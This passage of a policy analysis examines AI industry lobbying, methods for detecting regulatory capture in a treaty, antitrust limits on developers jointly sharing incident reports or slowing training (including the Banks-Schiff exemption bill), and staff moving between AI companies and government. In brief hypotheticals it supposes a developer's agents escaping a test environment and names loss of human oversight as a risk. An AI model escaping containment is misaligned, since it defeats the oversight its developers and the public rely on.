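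Spending suggests that more money has gone into resisting rules than into asking for them. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, with industry employing 85 percent of them. One of their interviewees said that companies took 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials that year. These figures don't separate lobbying for rules from lobbying against them, but Wei and colleagues cite published reports that many companies supporting regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

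Campaign spending is easier to classify as for or against stricter regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up its own funds. By contrast, Anthropic gave money to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Its February 2026 donation was $20 million, less than a fifth of what Leading the Future started with.

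OpenAI is hard to place in this comparison because it called for federal testing and audits while its president, Greg Brockman, paid for campaigns against strict rules. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations don't prove that OpenAI's proposals were insincere. But a negotiator would learn more about which limits OpenAI would fight for from its lobbyists' requests than from its published blueprint.

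Political spending alone doesn't prove influence. A fund may support a candidate who already agreed with it, and a company may spend heavily and lose. But the spending does make it less convincing that strict regulation is an easy way for incumbents to shut out competitors. If it were, more of the richest AI companies should have been funding campaigns for it.

### How to test a treaty for capture

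Negotiators could make capture much easier to detect by keeping better records than the people behind the EU code or the White House accord did. The most useful record would be a draft of each important clause, written by officials before they consulted any developer. Officials would archive these drafts and publish them once the treaty was signed. The drafts would be the best available evidence of the rules that would have passed without developers' input.

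Officials would also publish dated drafts, every written submission, and notes of every meeting with a company. Someone could then list each change to the text, who asked for it, who asked for the opposite, and what reason the drafters gave.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government consultations about AI, using language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies overwhelm officials with technical information. This fits the 2024 interviews, in which information overload was mentioned only once. It may also mean that companies make their best arguments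 in private conversations, which a study of public comments would miss.

A drafter's reference to a company's comment wouldn't prove influence either. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to show a court that they considered it before rejecting it. Investigators would have to compare drafts to see whether the text changed.

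A count of successful requests could show investigators where to start. If treaty negotiators accepted 15 of the 50 changes that only developers requested, and five of the 50 that only civil society groups requested, developers would have succeeded three times as often. That could mean they had privileged access, or that their engineers had noticed more mistakes. Investigators would need to read the 15 changes to find out.

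Suppose officials drafted a licensing threshold of 10^26 FLOP that counted the compute used to generate all synthetic data, and a developer persuaded them to exclude data that was publicly available. A model just above the threshold could then fall below it and no longer need a license. If nobody else had asked for the change, the records would be strong evidence that the developer had influenced the text, and it would be clear how the developer benefited.

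Anyone alleging capture would still need to argue that the exception harmed the public. The developer might say that nobody can reliably tell public synthetic data from other text, which was the Commission's reason for a similar exception. Independent engineers could test that claim. If they could identify most of the data, the exception would have exempted a powerful model from inspection for no good reason, and states should remove it. If they couldn't, the original clause would have been unenforceable, and the public would have lost little.

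The main weakness of comparing drafts is that officials may have adopted the companies' view before writing the first one. The comparison would then miss agenda-setting, the channel of influence that experts named most often in 2024. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warn of the opposite problem, that a rule can match an industry's wishes because the public wants the same thing.

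A treaty offers a partial solution that a national law doesn't, because several governments can write their own opening drafts. Officials in a country with no frontier developer have none to protect and have usually had less contact with the companies. If their draft and the American one both exempted internal use of a model, American lobbying would be an unlikely explanation. If only the American draft did, other delegations would have good reason to ask the American delegation who had suggested the exemption.

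## What antitrust law lets developers do together

Antitrust law, which most of the world calls competition law, rarely affects a company that answers negotiators' questions by itself. The legal risk arises when rivals agree with each other first, and several proposals for slowing AI development depend on agreements that may be illegal.

### The American and European rules

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", as Lawfare quotes it. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

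Some agreements are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them whatever their motives or effects. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, puts price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output in this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They would apply the rule of reason if two developers pooled staff to invent better safety tests, but probably not if the two simply agreed to sell fewer models.

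Safety arguments carry less weight here than most people would expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that courts may not consider whether competition is good or bad in a particular trade, because Congress had already decided that it is good. A developer that argued that racing makes developers careless would be making nearly the same argument.

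The Justice Department can prosecute clear cartels as crimes, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If three developers delayed their next models together and customers proved losses of $400 million, the damages would be $1.2 billion, and any one of the three could owe all of it. A company lawyer who saw a 5 percent chance of losing would put the expected cost at $60 million.

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit or control "technical development", a description that fits a joint slowdown fairly well. An agreement is exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no more restrictions than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Developers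 could argue that safer models are progress, but they would have to prove it.

In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because their engineers had agreed with Daimler's on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. The agreement let the companies avoid competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers were holding back a safety improvement, which is the reverse of what Amodei proposes, but the case shows that agreeing on a technical limit can be as illegal as fixing a price. Article 101 also applies to agreements made in California if they affect competition in Europe, so an exemption from Congress would not protect developers from European law.

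### Asking governments for a rule

American companies may jointly ask a government for a law that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), about a railroad publicity campaign against truckers, and extended it in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). In *Pennington*, large coal companies and a union had asked the Secretary of Labor to raise the minimum wage for firms that sold coal to a federal power agency, and smaller firms would have struggled to pay the higher wage. The Court said that joint efforts to influence officials do not violate antitrust law, even if the companies intend to eliminate competition. This rule, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, therefore protects companies that try to raise their rivals' costs, as long as a government makes the decision.

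The protection ends when companies restrain the market themselves to get the law they want. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C. refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The Court found the boycott illegal per se. Developers that jointly stopped training until governments signed a treaty would face a similar legal risk, although a court might treat them differently because they wouldn't be demanding more money.

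The other important limit applies to what companies do in private standards bodies. *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an electrical code that a private fire-safety association published and many American states and cities adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. They argued that this was a way of petitioning the governments that would adopt the code, but the Supreme Court refused them protection because they had a financial interest and had voted in a private body. The damages covered sales that the plastic conduit company lost because the code itself influenced buyers, independent of any law adopting it.

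It is less certain that American companies can safely petition a foreign government together. A trial court refused in 1971 to extend the protection to petitions to foreign governments, a federal appeals court extended it in 1983, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced in 1995 that they would treat petitions to American and foreign governments alike. There is even less legal authority on petitions to treaty bodies. A court would probably treat a committee of state delegates as governmental, but it might well treat the standards body ISO more like the fire-safety association, because ISO is non-governmental and companies' engineers help write its drafts. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by sending a paper to the American delegation and letting diplomats pass it on.

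### Four acts in rising order of risk

Suppose three rival developers want to help with a treaty that requires a license to train models above 10^26 FLOP. They are considering four joint acts, none of which an American court has yet ruled on in a case about frontier AI. The likely treatment under American law is:

| Act | Companies alone | Officials convene the talks | A treaty and national law require it |
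|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an incident report | Probably legal | Probably legal | Legal |
| Sending negotiators a joint technical paper | Protected, apart from side deals | The same | Legal |
| Agreeing a common threshold | Depends on what happens above it | Somewhat safer, but no immunity | Legal as far as the law requires it |
| Agreeing to slow training | Probably illegal | Still probably illegal | Legal as far as the law requires it |

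**Sharing an incident report.** If a developer finds that its agents escaped a test environment, it could tell other developers which flaw the agents used and how to fix it. A court would apply the rule of reason, and the exchange would probably pass easily because it makes everyone's products safer without reducing anyone's sales. The developer should leave out how long the incident will delay its next model and which customers have complained, because rivals could use those facts to set prices or release dates.

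The three developers could send a joint technical paper that recommends a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and explains how to measure it. Noerr-Pennington would protect the paper even if they chose the number to burden a competitor, but the doctrine would not protect everything they told each other while writing it. If they compared the size and timing of their next training runs to choose the number, a plaintiff could challenge that exchange separately. An independent engineer could instead collect each company's figures and show the others only a combined result.

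**Agreeing a common threshold.** Developers might agree, while the treaty is still being negotiated, that extra precautions should begin at 10^26 FLOP. If each promises only to get outside tests above that level, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the promise would be easier to defend if any company could use the tests on fair terms. If they also agree not to supply or hire anyone who ignores the threshold, the agreement would start to resemble a boycott. If each promises to stay below the threshold, the agreement would be an output limit. Under *Allied Tube*, members of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could not claim to be petitioning governments merely because governments might later adopt its standard.

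**Agreeing to slow training.** The three developers promise to wait 90 days between generations of models. This is close to a classic output restriction, and Holland & Knight expects that no safety argument would save an agreement a court classified that way. A court might still hesitate to condemn it outright, because training is research and judges have no experience with such agreements. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court gave an output limit the fuller hearing because a sports league cannot exist without some agreed rules, but struck it down. The developers could get the same hearing and still lose under *Professional Engineers*.

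Each company remains free to slow down by itself, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next training run, even if it knows that others might follow. But if one company privately told another "we'll wait if you will", and the other accepted, the exchange would be strong evidence of an agreement. Holland & Knight suggests a legally safer form of cooperation, in which companies invest in safety research together but set their development timetables independently. However, this leaves out the mutual promise that would let a worried company slow down without falling behind its competitors.

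### If a government convenes the talks or a treaty requires the conduct

An official's presence doesn't by itself protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices argued that federal employees knew about the scheme. The Supreme Court said that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave no immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for getting approval and the companies hadn't followed it.

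The companies that signed the White House accord met members of Trump's AI task force on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Shared deadlines for extra safety work carry little antitrust risk, since they don't limit what anyone trains or sells. But the officials could not have made it legal for the six companies to agree on release dates at the meeting.

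Congress can give officials that power. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and the attorney general approves, but Congress wrote it mainly to expand production, so it would be an awkward basis for a slowdown. A closer precedent is a 1974 agreement among oil-importing states to share supplies in an emergency, which required rival oil companies to exchange information and redirect shipments. In 1975 Congress passed a law that gave American companies an antitrust defense for carrying out the program and had the Justice Department and the FTC monitor them. An AI treaty that needed developers to coordinate could include a promise by each state to pass a similar law.

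Many treaty duties wouldn't require an antitrust exemption. If Congress banned unlicensed training above 10^26 FLOP, each developer could obey the law without making any agreement with its rivals. Developers still couldn't agree among themselves to a lower limit, such as 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A joint statement by two presidents wouldn't change what antitrust law allows, because it isn't law. Companies that together carried out a quick, non-binding deal of this kind could therefore be sued, which is another drawback of deals that avoid the Senate.

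European law draws a similar line. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997 that companies escape the competition rules if national law requires their conduct or leaves them no room to compete, but not if a government merely encourages them. Chinese developers under orders from Beijing would have some protection in American courts. In 2013 a US jury ordered two Chinese companies to pay about $147 million for fixing the price of vitamin C. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021, 16 years after it began, out of respect for the Chinese rules that had required the companies to coordinate.

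### Existing ways to get legal comfort

In a business review, a company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which states in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by Schnabel and Crane, objects that both often take months, but the agencies can set shorter deadlines. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests about public health within seven days. A letter doesn't prevent private plaintiffs or state governments from suing, though a judge may find it persuasive.

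The Justice Department and the FTC also said in a 2014 policy statement that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to sharing technical details of cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack. They distinguished these details from prices, costs and business plans. The statement would be a good model for incident reports, but according to Mondaq it doesn't resolve whether companies may agree on capabilities or release dates. Congress went further in 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. That law is temporary, and political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have held up a long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax.

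The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing, they are also liable only for the actual loss, so the $1.2 billion in the earlier example would become $400 million. The act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, so a shared safety laboratory could qualify but a joint slowdown could not. In 2004 Congress extended the act to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, though not to the companies that take part in them. Schnabel and Crane add that researchers who need to warn a rival immediately can't wait for a formal contract.

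The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in late 2024 and have asked for public comments on a replacement.

### The dispute of 2026

A footnote in Amodei's September essay mentioned "waivers of antitrust restrictions" as a way to permit some kinds of coordination. Three days later, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to NDTV Profit. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Lehane may have been thinking of standards and incident reports, which are much easier to defend under antitrust law than a slowdown.

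FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning the companies wanted protection from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Antitrust Division at the Justice Department, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work, but said that anyone at a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance.

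Two officials from the Biden administration also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, wrote that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Gail Slater, who held Kanter's job under Trump, supported a narrower exemption, which she called "well crafted" to limit the risk to competition (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026).

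Kanter is probably right that existing law allows developers to share an incident report, and Amodei is probably right that they would need new legal authority to agree to slow training. Officials who say that existing law allows safety cooperation usually mean acts like sharing reports, so companies shouldn't rely on those assurances when considering an agreement to slow training.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

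Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed the exemption that Slater praised. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk, including theft by China, help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human oversight, and AI that improves itself in a way that could cause one of the other harms. Companies could exchange information and assistance to reduce these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit training, testing or release if they first sent the Justice Department a notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction.

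Suppose the three developers agree not to train models with more than 10^26 FLOP until states finish their treaty, because larger models might escape control. They could start the pause as soon as they sent the notice, without waiting for approval. If a customer sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their action had another purpose. An email showing that one of them welcomed the pause because its next model was late could defeat that defense. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop the pause if it was likely to increase AI risks overall, for instance by helping a less careful developer catch up.

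The sponsors say that the bill explicitly prohibits price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. But the text applies these prohibitions only to sharing information and assistance, so the "exclusive purpose" test would apply instead to a company accused of using a joint delay to divide a market. That test is strict, but Congress could easily extend the prohibitions to joint delays.

The bill would also keep companies' notices secret, including from freedom-of-information requests. Treaty negotiators could then find that developers already follow a common limit, but not know who proposed it or why. Congress could let the American delegation see the notices, or have them published with the sensitive details removed.

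#### What happened to it in Congress

The sponsors tried to attach the exemption to the yearly defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, Representative Bob Latta offered a version for the House bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Schiff and Banks filed theirs in the Senate on 13 July (Congressional Record, 2026) and introduced it as a separate bill ten days later. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version.

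The July amendment is narrower than the separate bill in one way. It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay, while the bill would protect companies that "enter into agreements" to delay. Under the amendment, the three developers could plan their pause but might have to argue in court that the exemption covered the pause itself.

Reports differ on how far the exemption got. In mid-September, NDTV Profit quoted an unnamed source as saying it was already part of the defense bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators "had secured" it earlier in the year, which suggests it may since have run into trouble. In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that the final defense package would include three measures on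 chip exports and could appear within days. As far as public reports show, nobody had confirmed whether the package would include the antitrust exemption. If it doesn't, and the separate bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again. Another attempt seems likely, because one of the House sponsors, George Whitesides, now co-chairs a caucus on AI safety, according to Lau and colleagues.

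### For and against an exemption

Schnabel and Crane argue that antitrust law is too uncertain for company lawyers to let researchers call their counterparts at a rival whenever they find a danger, and that startups can least afford to have someone check each call. Their main example is Chinese companies' distillation of American models. The director of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had talked cautiously about how to detect distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it.

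They also describe a problem that information sharing can't solve. Suppose three American developers have equally capable models and two of them limit access to trusted customers. A Chinese company can still copy the third developer's model, so the first two lose sales without preventing the copying. Each might accept a limit that bound all three, but agreeing to one could be illegal per se. Companies that would like to give the government 90 days to examine a model before release, instead of the voluntary 30, face the same problem.

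Schnabel and Crane think guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would help but would leave private and state lawsuits possible. They point out that Congress still found the 2015 cybersecurity law necessary 20 months after the agencies' policy statement. They disclose that they helped develop an earlier legislative proposal and that their organization advised the sponsors of this one. Much of their evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation comes from the companies and their employees, who may find it easier to blame the law than to admit that they don't want to help a rival. Schnabel and Crane accept that rivalry plays some part.

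Most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reject a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One says industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warns that Congress could write a rule that technology soon makes obsolete, whereas agencies can more easily amend or withdraw guidance. The same expert worries that if judges are allowed to excuse a restraint on competition because it makes AI safer, they could also excuse restraints for many other social goals.

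That last worry is a better argument against stretching the rule of reason than against an exemption. If Congress decides that a particular danger justifies a joint delay, judges don't have to make that choice, and the precedent is limited to the risks named in the statute. The experts are more convincing about incident reports and safety tests, where the law is already fairly favorable and a prompt letter from the Justice Department might be enough to reassure a cautious lawyer.

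One of the Chamber's contributors would rather have the government slow development by regulating frontier models directly than let developers coordinate a slowdown. A legal limit would bind even companies that refused to join an agreement, and officials would set it. But Congress has passed no such limit, and a treaty could take years. An antitrust exemption would matter most until then, so Congress could make it expire after two or three years, or when a law or treaty on the same risk takes effect. Developers would then have less reason to prefer their own agreement to the one governments were negotiating.

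## Staff who move between developers and government AI bodies

Developers can influence a treaty without making a formal submission, because some of their former employees work for governments and some former officials work for them. An engineer hired from a developer can help a government delegation notice when a company's answer leaves something out. Developers that hire former negotiators learn which arguments officials take seriously and which people to contact.

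### Moves in both directions

The American and British AI institutes recruited senior people from developers early on. Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. The British institute appointed Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, as its chief technology officer.

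The US institute is now called CAISI. The Commerce Department says part of its job is to represent American interests abroad, so its staffing matters for a treaty. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then replaced him almost immediately with Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department changed its mind. According to *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026), the Washington Post's sources said that he started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday, partly over his time at Anthropic.

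Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Fall had resigned after three months. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had no permanent director and cited reports that the White House had forced out both men. Any engineer considering a move from a developer to CAISI would have wondered how long the job would last.

Former officials have also joined developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy in Joe Biden's White House, became Anthropic's head of national security. George Osborne, Britain's finance minister until 2016, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to lead its work with national governments. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral.

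Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became a paid part-time adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted former ministers' new jobs, said in its *Advice Letter* (2025) that he had set up the British institute and was the driving force behind the 2023 AI Safety Summit. It found no sign that the post was a reward for anything he did in office. He had met Anthropic only once as prime minister, at a roundtable with other companies. He said he would give his pay to charity.

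Developers hire some people who know a lot about arms control. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's first global affairs chief, previously co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. He also co-led a study that informed SB 53. Anthropic has advertised for a chemical weapons specialist with at least five years' experience in the field. Sofi argues that no one in government matches the technical depth of such specialists. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA to defend itself against foreign spies. If this hiring continues, the people best qualified to negotiate or inspect for a government may already work for the companies it wants to inspect.

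Other arrangements let people work for a government without leaving their company. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth of Meta. The much larger US Tech Force aims to hire about 1,000 technologists a year for one- or two-year terms, with support from about 30 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, according to LawAI. Companies can nominate employees and help alumni find private jobs, according to OPM, the federal personnel office that runs the program.

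Most Tech Force recruits will be early in their careers. According to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), OPM also wants more than 100 managers from partner companies, and they are the most likely to remain employed by their companies while in the program. The program is mainly for modernizing government computer systems, so few of its members are likely to work on a treaty. But OPM's director, Kupor, says in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026) that the office is planning more exchanges of this kind, and an AI body could copy the terms.

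The Tech Force figures are targets for the whole federal government. As far as public sources show, nobody has counted all the moves between frontier developers and government AI bodies. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), a list kept for the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, covers only one administration and one direction of movement. A list of names also can't show how common such moves are, because that depends on staff size. Twelve departures to developers would be alarming at an agency with 15 technical staff but unremarkable at one with 300.

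### How a move could affect the text

*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), written for the same advocacy group, calls the revolving door "another tool in the AI industry's toolbox" for winning lax rules and government contracts. Research on other industries supports part of this claim, but the effect depends on why the company is hiring.

An official who hopes to work for a developer later may avoid annoying it. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents seemed to be of lower quality. US limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government apply only above a certain salary. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) found that many regulators kept their pay just below that level, apparently to protect their chances in industry,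 and that these regulators issued fewer and less costly rules.

The hope of a later job in industry can also make officials stricter. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers who handled accounting fraud cases for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later left for private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively than those who stayed, probably because tough cases demonstrated their skill. A developer might similarly want to hire the person who wrote a strict inspection clause, since that person would know best how to comply with it. But a securities lawyer can choose among hundreds of firms, while an official who specializes in frontier AI has only a handful of possible employers and so has more reason not to offend any of them.

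Shared assumptions can affect a text even if nobody wants a job or owns any shares. An engineer who spent five years scheduling training jobs may define a training run as one uninterrupted job, a definition that would have exempted the staged model in the earlier licensing example. But a person's background is a poor guide to their decisions. Gary Gensler spent 18 years at the bank Goldman Sachs. As a Treasury official in 2000, he supported exempting most trading in swaps, a type of financial contract, from regulation. After the 2008 crisis, he led the agency that oversees such trading and wrote strict rules for swaps despite the banks' opposition.

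A developer and a government can also agree on a policy before anyone moves between them. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, urged senators on Anthropic's behalf to keep strict limits on chip sales to China. He praised the October 2022 limits, which were introduced while he worked at the White House. Anthropic may well have hired him because he already held the view it wanted to promote. A Chinese delegation would still notice that the same person had argued for those limits both in government and for Anthropic.

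The monetary value of personal contacts is easier to estimate. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24 percent, which suggests that clients had been paying for access as well as expertise. In a treaty negotiation, a developer might learn about a lower compute threshold from a friend in government weeks before its rivals heard. Contacts help governments too, because an official who knows the right engineer can find out in an hour what might take a month to get through a formal request.

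Shares that officials keep in a former employer are the simplest influence to understand, since the officials gain when the company does. They are also the easiest to regulate, because officials can disclose them and usually sell them.

### The usual rules and what they miss

Governments mostly use four kinds of rule: disclosure of interests, recusal, divestment (making officials sell assets that create a conflict of interest), and cooling-off periods, which limit what former officials can do for a new employer.

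| | In office | After leaving | Gap for an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive branch | Recusal from matters that affect the official's own or employer's finances; divestment in some cases | Senior officials can't lobby their old agency for at least a year | Junior technical staff escape the one-year ban |
| UK government | Declaration of interests, then recusal or sale where needed | Former ministers usually can't lobby the UK government for two years | Lobbying bans don't cover other governments |
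| European Commission | Staff must not handle matters in which they have a personal interest | Staff report new jobs for two years; senior staff can't lobby old colleagues for one | Member states' delegations follow national rules |

American law has one rule written for negotiators. For a year after leaving government, an official who worked on a treaty can't use confidential information from the talks to advise anyone else about them. But the rule applies only to agreements that need the Senate's consent. If Trump and Xi made a quick, non-binding deal, an American who helped draft it could leave the next day and advise a developer on it without breaking this rule. A year is also short compared with negotiations as long as those for START.

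American officials can also get a waiver from the recusal rule if their financial interest is too small to affect their judgment. In 2025, the White House gave waivers to David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI and cryptocurrency while keeping some investments in both.

Sunak's case shows how quickly British limits expire. For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the UK government for Anthropic, contact it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government contracts. He could give only broad advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics. He left office in July 2024, according to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, so those limits ended in July 2026, about nine months after the committee published its letter. Only the ban on using privileged information has no end date, though members of Parliament are separately barred from paid lobbying. The rules had lapsed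 for Osborne years before he joined OpenAI.

An international inspectorate would find it harder than a national body to protect developers' secrets after its staff leave. The organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention generally limits its staff to seven years, so nearly all of its inspectors eventually need another job. They promise to keep secrets for five years after they leave. An AI inspector who had visited many developers' data centers would be very valuable to a competitor, but AI changes quickly enough that a similar promise would protect most secrets until they were out of date. Enforcing it would be difficult because an agency has little power over former staff, whom it can no longer dismiss. States could solve this by making breaches a crime under their own laws, or the agency could hold back part of an inspector's final pay until the five years ended.

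### An engineer with unvested shares

Technology companies often pay employees partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, in installments as long as they stay. US law bans outside pay for government work, and both the official and the company can face prison for breaking the ban. Kupor argues that recruits would refuse to come if they had to give up their unvested shares.

In March 2026, the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that Tech Force members on unpaid leave can generally keep receiving shares that their companies awarded earlier, treating the shares as pay for past work. It also advised companies to make any discretionary awards before deciding whom to nominate, and warned that new awards during government service could be illegal.

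Suppose a compute engineer at a listed frontier developer received an award of $1.2 million in shares in December 2025, payable in 12 equal quarterly installments. By January 2027 she has received four. She then takes a year's unpaid leave to join CAISI, where officials ask her to draft a clause setting the threshold for a training license at either 5 × 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Her company's next model will need 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would need a license only under the lower threshold.

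She has $800,000 in unvested shares, half of which she will receive during her year in government. If the lower threshold reduced the company's share price by 5 percent, choosing it would cost her $40,000, a quarter of a $160,000 government salary.

The Justice Department's opinion doesn't clear her to write the clause. The department's lawyers assumed that Tech Force members would stay out of any matter affecting their company and would work on "discrete technology projects and not in policymaking positions". The recusal law would probably bar her anyway. It treats her employer's financial interests as her own, and it covers policy aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies, such as frontier developers. The law also covers advice, so she couldn't advise a colleague who wrote the final wording instead. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW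 that advising on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" there.

She could instead resign from the company, which would normally cost her the $800,000. A separate American rule would usually bar her for a year from matters in which her former employer is a party, such as its license application. A general treaty clause isn't that kind of matter, so she could start drafting one on her first day. Her financial interest would be gone, but she would still have friends at the company and think about compute the way people there do.

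The legal position would be less clear if she worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither was publicly traded when the opinion appeared, and the government's lawyers did not consider shares in start-ups. Such shares are also harder to value or sell, so an ethics officer would struggle to work out how much she stood to gain.

The safest way for CAISI to use an engineer's knowledge may be to leave her at the AI company. She could send CAISI a signed explanation of how engineers count training compute, which officials could publish and ask a rival company to check. If she took leave to become a government official, giving the same advice could be a crime because of her financial ties to the company. CAISI should reserve its posts for engineers who have cut those ties, or give those on leave work that doesn't affect their employer.

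### Pay and expertise

Strict rules on owning shares would keep out many of the people governments most need. A government could compensate recruits for what they give up, if its legislature allowed it. At $800,000 each, compensating 20 engineers would cost $16 million before salaries, more than the $10 million for CAISI mentioned on the *ModelTalk* podcast. The expense would still be worthwhile if those engineers stopped a developer from getting a threshold doubled, but it would be hard to justify to other civil servants.

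Hiring people some time after they leave a developer would cost less, but their knowledge would be older. If half of what an engineer knows about current methods goes out of date each year, only a quarter would still be useful after a two-year gap between jobs. Long gaps therefore make more sense for people leaving government, whose confidential knowledge should go out of date before a developer can use it. People joining government could instead sell their shares and recuse themselves from matters involving their old employer, which would protect the public and waste less expertise.

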